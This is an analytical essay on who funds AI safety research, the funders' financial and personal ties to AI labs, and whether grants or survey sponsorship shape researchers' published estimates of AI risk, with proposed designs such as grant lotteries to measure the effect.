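Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

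Most of the figures below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide in which many amounts are estimates. The figure for the Future of Life Institute comes from the institute's *Finances* and covers all its grants to charities.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna |
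| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | – |
| Future of Life Institute | $27 million | – | Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |

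Coefficient provided about 70% of the roughly $550 million that the bulletin lists for 2025, and its share may fall to about 55% in 2026. Its share looks smaller under a broader definition of the field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a total of $450–750 million for AI safety and security, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22–37%.

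Few people decide where the money goes. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only two people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its staff, says most of the capital donors hope to spend is waiting on a "tiny number" of advisers. A researcher who doesn't convince those advisers has few other places to apply. Coefficient acknowledges that other funders could correct its blind spots, and says that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source.

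The Future of Life Institute is funded largely by Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, which InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values at $665.8 million. The institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions. Its income in 2023 was about $625,000, but it spent $46.2 million in 2025. With a reserve that large, it could keep warning about AI for years without new donations.

Researchers who care more about AI's present harms can seek money from other funders. The grants website Granted AI reports that Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of foundations, focused its first awards on AI's effects on democratic society and gave nothing to technical safety organisations.

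### Funders' ties to the labs

Some of this money depends on the success of the companies that safety researchers study. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Bass (2026), a critic posting on X, estimates that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn is also heavily invested in AI.

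More such money is coming, as Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at about $38 billion in March 2026, before the company listed its shares. The technology site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI labs is coming to depend on the labs' valuations.

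Some people have also held roles at both Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reports. He now works at Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. Joe Carlsmith, who led a team at Open Philanthropy that studied AI risks, moved to Anthropic in November 2025.

Critics disagree about which way these ties would bias the funders. Bass applies Andrew Ng's complaint about large companies to the whole network, which Bass thinks spreads fear because fear helps Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient won't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". In her view, the ties lead funders to reward people who aren't alarmed enough.

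If Bass's figure is right, a campaign that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would cost Good Ventures about $770 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined. That is a reason not to fund such a campaign, though Moskovitz and Tuna wouldn't lose money personally, because a charity already owns the shares. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

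Some recipients have rules to protect their independence. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The rule it described doesn't mention foundations that own AI shares, the link Bass objects to, but METR said it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs, while the Future of Life Institute refuses it. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient, a conflict of interest that it discloses.

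### Do grants reward alarm?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns about AI, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that more people are reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI and its regulation. Critics like her and Bass describe a cycle in which donors who fear AI pay people to study and publicise the danger. Anyone who concludes that the danger is small has little to study and finds other work. The remaining specialists publish alarming estimates, journalists report them, and the publicity attracts new donors.

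Donors now pay for some journalism about AI as well. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement is funding coverage of AI. The Future of Life Institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025.

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the related accusation that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*. He was attacking a company that might gain from regulation, so even if he was right, it wouldn't show that grants had changed what researchers at charities believe. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but Fortune (2025) notes that his firm owns part of it.

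Elmore's complaint suggests that the most alarmed groups are not the best funded, as they should be if grants simply rewarded alarm. Transformer expects Anthropic's employees to give little to groups that oppose regulation, and little to PauseAI or MIRI, whose staff gave the highest estimates in Bensinger's 2021 survey. Donors may therefore favour people in the middle, who think AI is dangerous enough to need a lot of research but don't want to halt AI development. This would narrow the range of funded opinion, and could lower the average estimate as easily as raise it.

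The funders' main reply is that beliefs about AI risk came before the funding. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that his team set out to investigate whether AI would arrive soon, advance fast, have big effects and turn out badly. The team's purpose was to check beliefs that already drove the organisation's priorities.

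Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher and critic of effective altruism, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was worried about AI and belonged to the effective altruist network before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Goertzel offers this as a reason to distrust Coxon's story of sudden alarm. If Goertzel is right, neither job caused Coxon's fear, but the example doesn't establish whether the network did.

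Another reply is that people who wanted money would work for a lab. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that some people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. Someone who turns down that pay to work at a charity clearly isn't there for the salary. But the reply is weaker for a philosopher or policy analyst with no offer from a lab, because a grant may be their best-paid option. An engineer also wouldn't have to lower her estimate of the risk to take the better-paid job, because labs hire people to reduce the dangers of AI too.

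Donors also don't need high estimates to justify their grants. Berger told Smith that AI risk originally interested his organisation as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A researcher could lower her estimate from 30% to 5% and still make that case in her next application, but perhaps not if she lowered it to 0.01%.

The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median estimate of 5%, and most of them work in universities or companies and don't make their living from safety grants. Philanthropy therefore can't easily explain why ordinary researchers take the risk seriously, though it could help explain why safety leaders gave a median of 25%.

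### Why funding and selection look the same

Suppose that 20 researchers with grants give an average risk estimate of 30%, and 20 without grants average 10%. A donor may have chosen people who were already at 30%. Alternatively, all 40 may have started at 10%, and the money may have raised the recipients' estimates by 20 points. In either case, a survey taken after the grants would find the same gap, and recipients would honestly say that they believed what they wrote.

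Changes over time are ambiguous too. Coefficient's spending on AI safety has grown about sixfold since 2024, while many specialists' timelines have shortened. Coefficient says it is giving more partly because experts, including the head of its grantmaking on AI, now expect powerful AI sooner. So the estimates affected the funding, and the two would be correlated even if the funding had no effect on the estimates. Superforecasters, who mostly don't depend on safety grants, also came to expect more from AI during this period.

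Grants can change which views the public hears without changing anyone's mind, just as career choice can raise the average risk estimate among safety researchers. If donors mostly support people who are already worried about AI, the people who can afford to write about it full time will be more worried, on average, than the wider group who would like to. Critics are probably right that this happens, because donors have to choose which researchers to fund. This is a reason to seek out the views of unfunded people, but not a reason to assume that funded people are insincere.

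### Who paid for the surveys

The donors who support safety research have also paid for much of the research on what people think about AI. This table gives a central result from each of five studies:

| Study | Funding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI Impacts, whose backers include Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds | Median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment |
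| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Medians of 0.12% for skeptics and 20% for concerned participants |
| LEAP, 2026 | Open Philanthropy | Experts' median of 2% for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 |
| Karger and colleagues | Open Philanthropy | Economists' median forecast of 2.5% growth |
| National security survey, 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Median of 33% for AI outside human control within ten years |

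The results don't consistently favour the sponsors' views. Open Philanthropy's staff took seriously the idea that AI could transform the world within decades, but Karger and colleagues, funded by its grant, reported that most experts expected nearly normal economic growth. The 2023 exercise gave as much space to people who considered extinction very unlikely as to people who feared it. However, readers can't tell from published studies whether a sponsor turned down proposals that seemed likely to produce unwelcome results.

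Sponsors and researchers can control a survey's questions more than its answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he thought many questions took the danger of extinction for granted. He objected that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. However, the widely reported median of 5% came from a question that did not require this assumption, and the median was also 5% on the question that did.

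Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts hadn't invited people who publish at AI ethics conferences to take its survey. Those researchers might well have given lower estimates of extinction risk. Katja Grace, the survey's co-lead, replied that her colleagues hold varied views and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She also thinks at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction risk. That seems reasonable, but a sponsor who funds only one survey still decides which risk gets press coverage.

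The national security survey is a good case for comparing respondents' answers with how they were presented. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. The report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 people who responded between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and the report states that the authors alone are responsible for its analysis.

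The median of 33% for AI operating outside human control has a margin of error of at least 10 percentage points, because 111 people answered and the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%. The same respondents were much less worried about mass death. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050, so the median must have been below 5%. That event would be about one-eightieth as deadly as the one to which LEAP's experts gave 2%.

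The release emphasised more alarming results. It said that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to maintain US leadership in AI. That group includes anyone who estimated the risk at 1% and was willing to accept 1%. The release also said that 33% expected AI to escape human control, apparently mistaking the median probability for a share of respondents. An official at the Future of Life Institute called the survey a "wake up call".

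The comparisons in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report make short timelines look more widely accepted among forecasters than they are. They write that their respondents' timelines, with AGI most likely around 2032, are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and Metaculus. They don't mention in that passage that LEAP's experts, answering in the same months, gave a conditional date of 2050. The definitions differ, and the choice of comparison may have had nothing to do with the sponsor.

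A survey could measure the effect of its sponsor's name directly. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023. If effective altruist donors and an industry association had both paid for the survey, AI Impacts could have named only the donors to a random half of the researchers and only the association to the other half. A similar response rate would have given nearly 1,400 answers per version, enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points in mean catastrophe estimates. The experiment would also have shown whether sceptics are more likely to ignore a survey when they distrust the people paying for it.

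### Company money in universities

Companies also fund academics, and critics of that funding expect the opposite bias. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists. They traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies.

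The Abdallas didn't ask these professors how dangerous they thought AI was, so their study shows that companies could have influenced the professors' views, but not whether they did. The study still complicates comparisons between universities and companies, because Grace and colleagues counted a professor with a company grant as an academic. If company money lowers catastrophe estimates, it would lower them among academics as well as employees, and the two groups could end up with the same median of 5%.

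Companies are also paying for research on AI's effects on society. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic promised $200 million in June 2026 to help workers displaced by AI, starting with studies of the problems AI adoption causes. Several respondents in the national security survey worried that officials lacked the expertise to check what companies told them. A government adviser who wants a view independent of both labs and safety donors may have to look for researchers funded by public grants.

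### How to measure the effect of a grant

None of the surveys discussed here has published estimates broken down by who funds the respondents. Researchers could match respondents' names to public lists of grants, but most large grants go to organisations. For example, Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years, but we can't tell from that amount what any employee believes.

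Small grants to individuals would make a better test, because any change in a recipient's estimate would be easier to attribute to the money. A fellowship also provides training and new colleagues, whereas a small grant may let someone continue the same work in the same place. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average.

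The successor fund could adapt the study of fellowship applicants suggested earlier, in which selectors never see the applicants' estimates and all applicants give new estimates each year. The fund would draw lots among applicants near the funding threshold, so that chance decided which of them received grants. Outside researchers would keep collecting estimates from both groups after the grants ended. With 100 people in each group and a correlation of 0.8 between first-year and later estimates, they could reliably detect an effect of funding of about 6 percentage points.

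The winners and losers of a grant lottery should keep giving similar estimates if donors merely choose people who are already worried, but their estimates should diverge if the money changes beliefs. Winners will also have had more time to read and think, so they could diverge because of what they learned. Changes due to learning should mostly last after the grant ends, while changes due to needing the next grant should fade once the person has another source of income. However, people may stick to estimates they have published, which would make an incentive effect look like learning.

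The draw wouldn't show what happens in an organisation where dozens of salaries depend on one donor, but the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 provides a rough test. Its charitable fund had promised money to many groups connected with effective altruism, and they lost it for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. Researchers could compare how staff writing about AI risk changed after the collapse at those groups and at similar groups with other donors. ChatGPT was released the same month, but staff at both sets of groups would have seen it. A crash in AI company valuations would also cut grants, but it would be a much worse test because it would give everyone a reason to expect slower progress.
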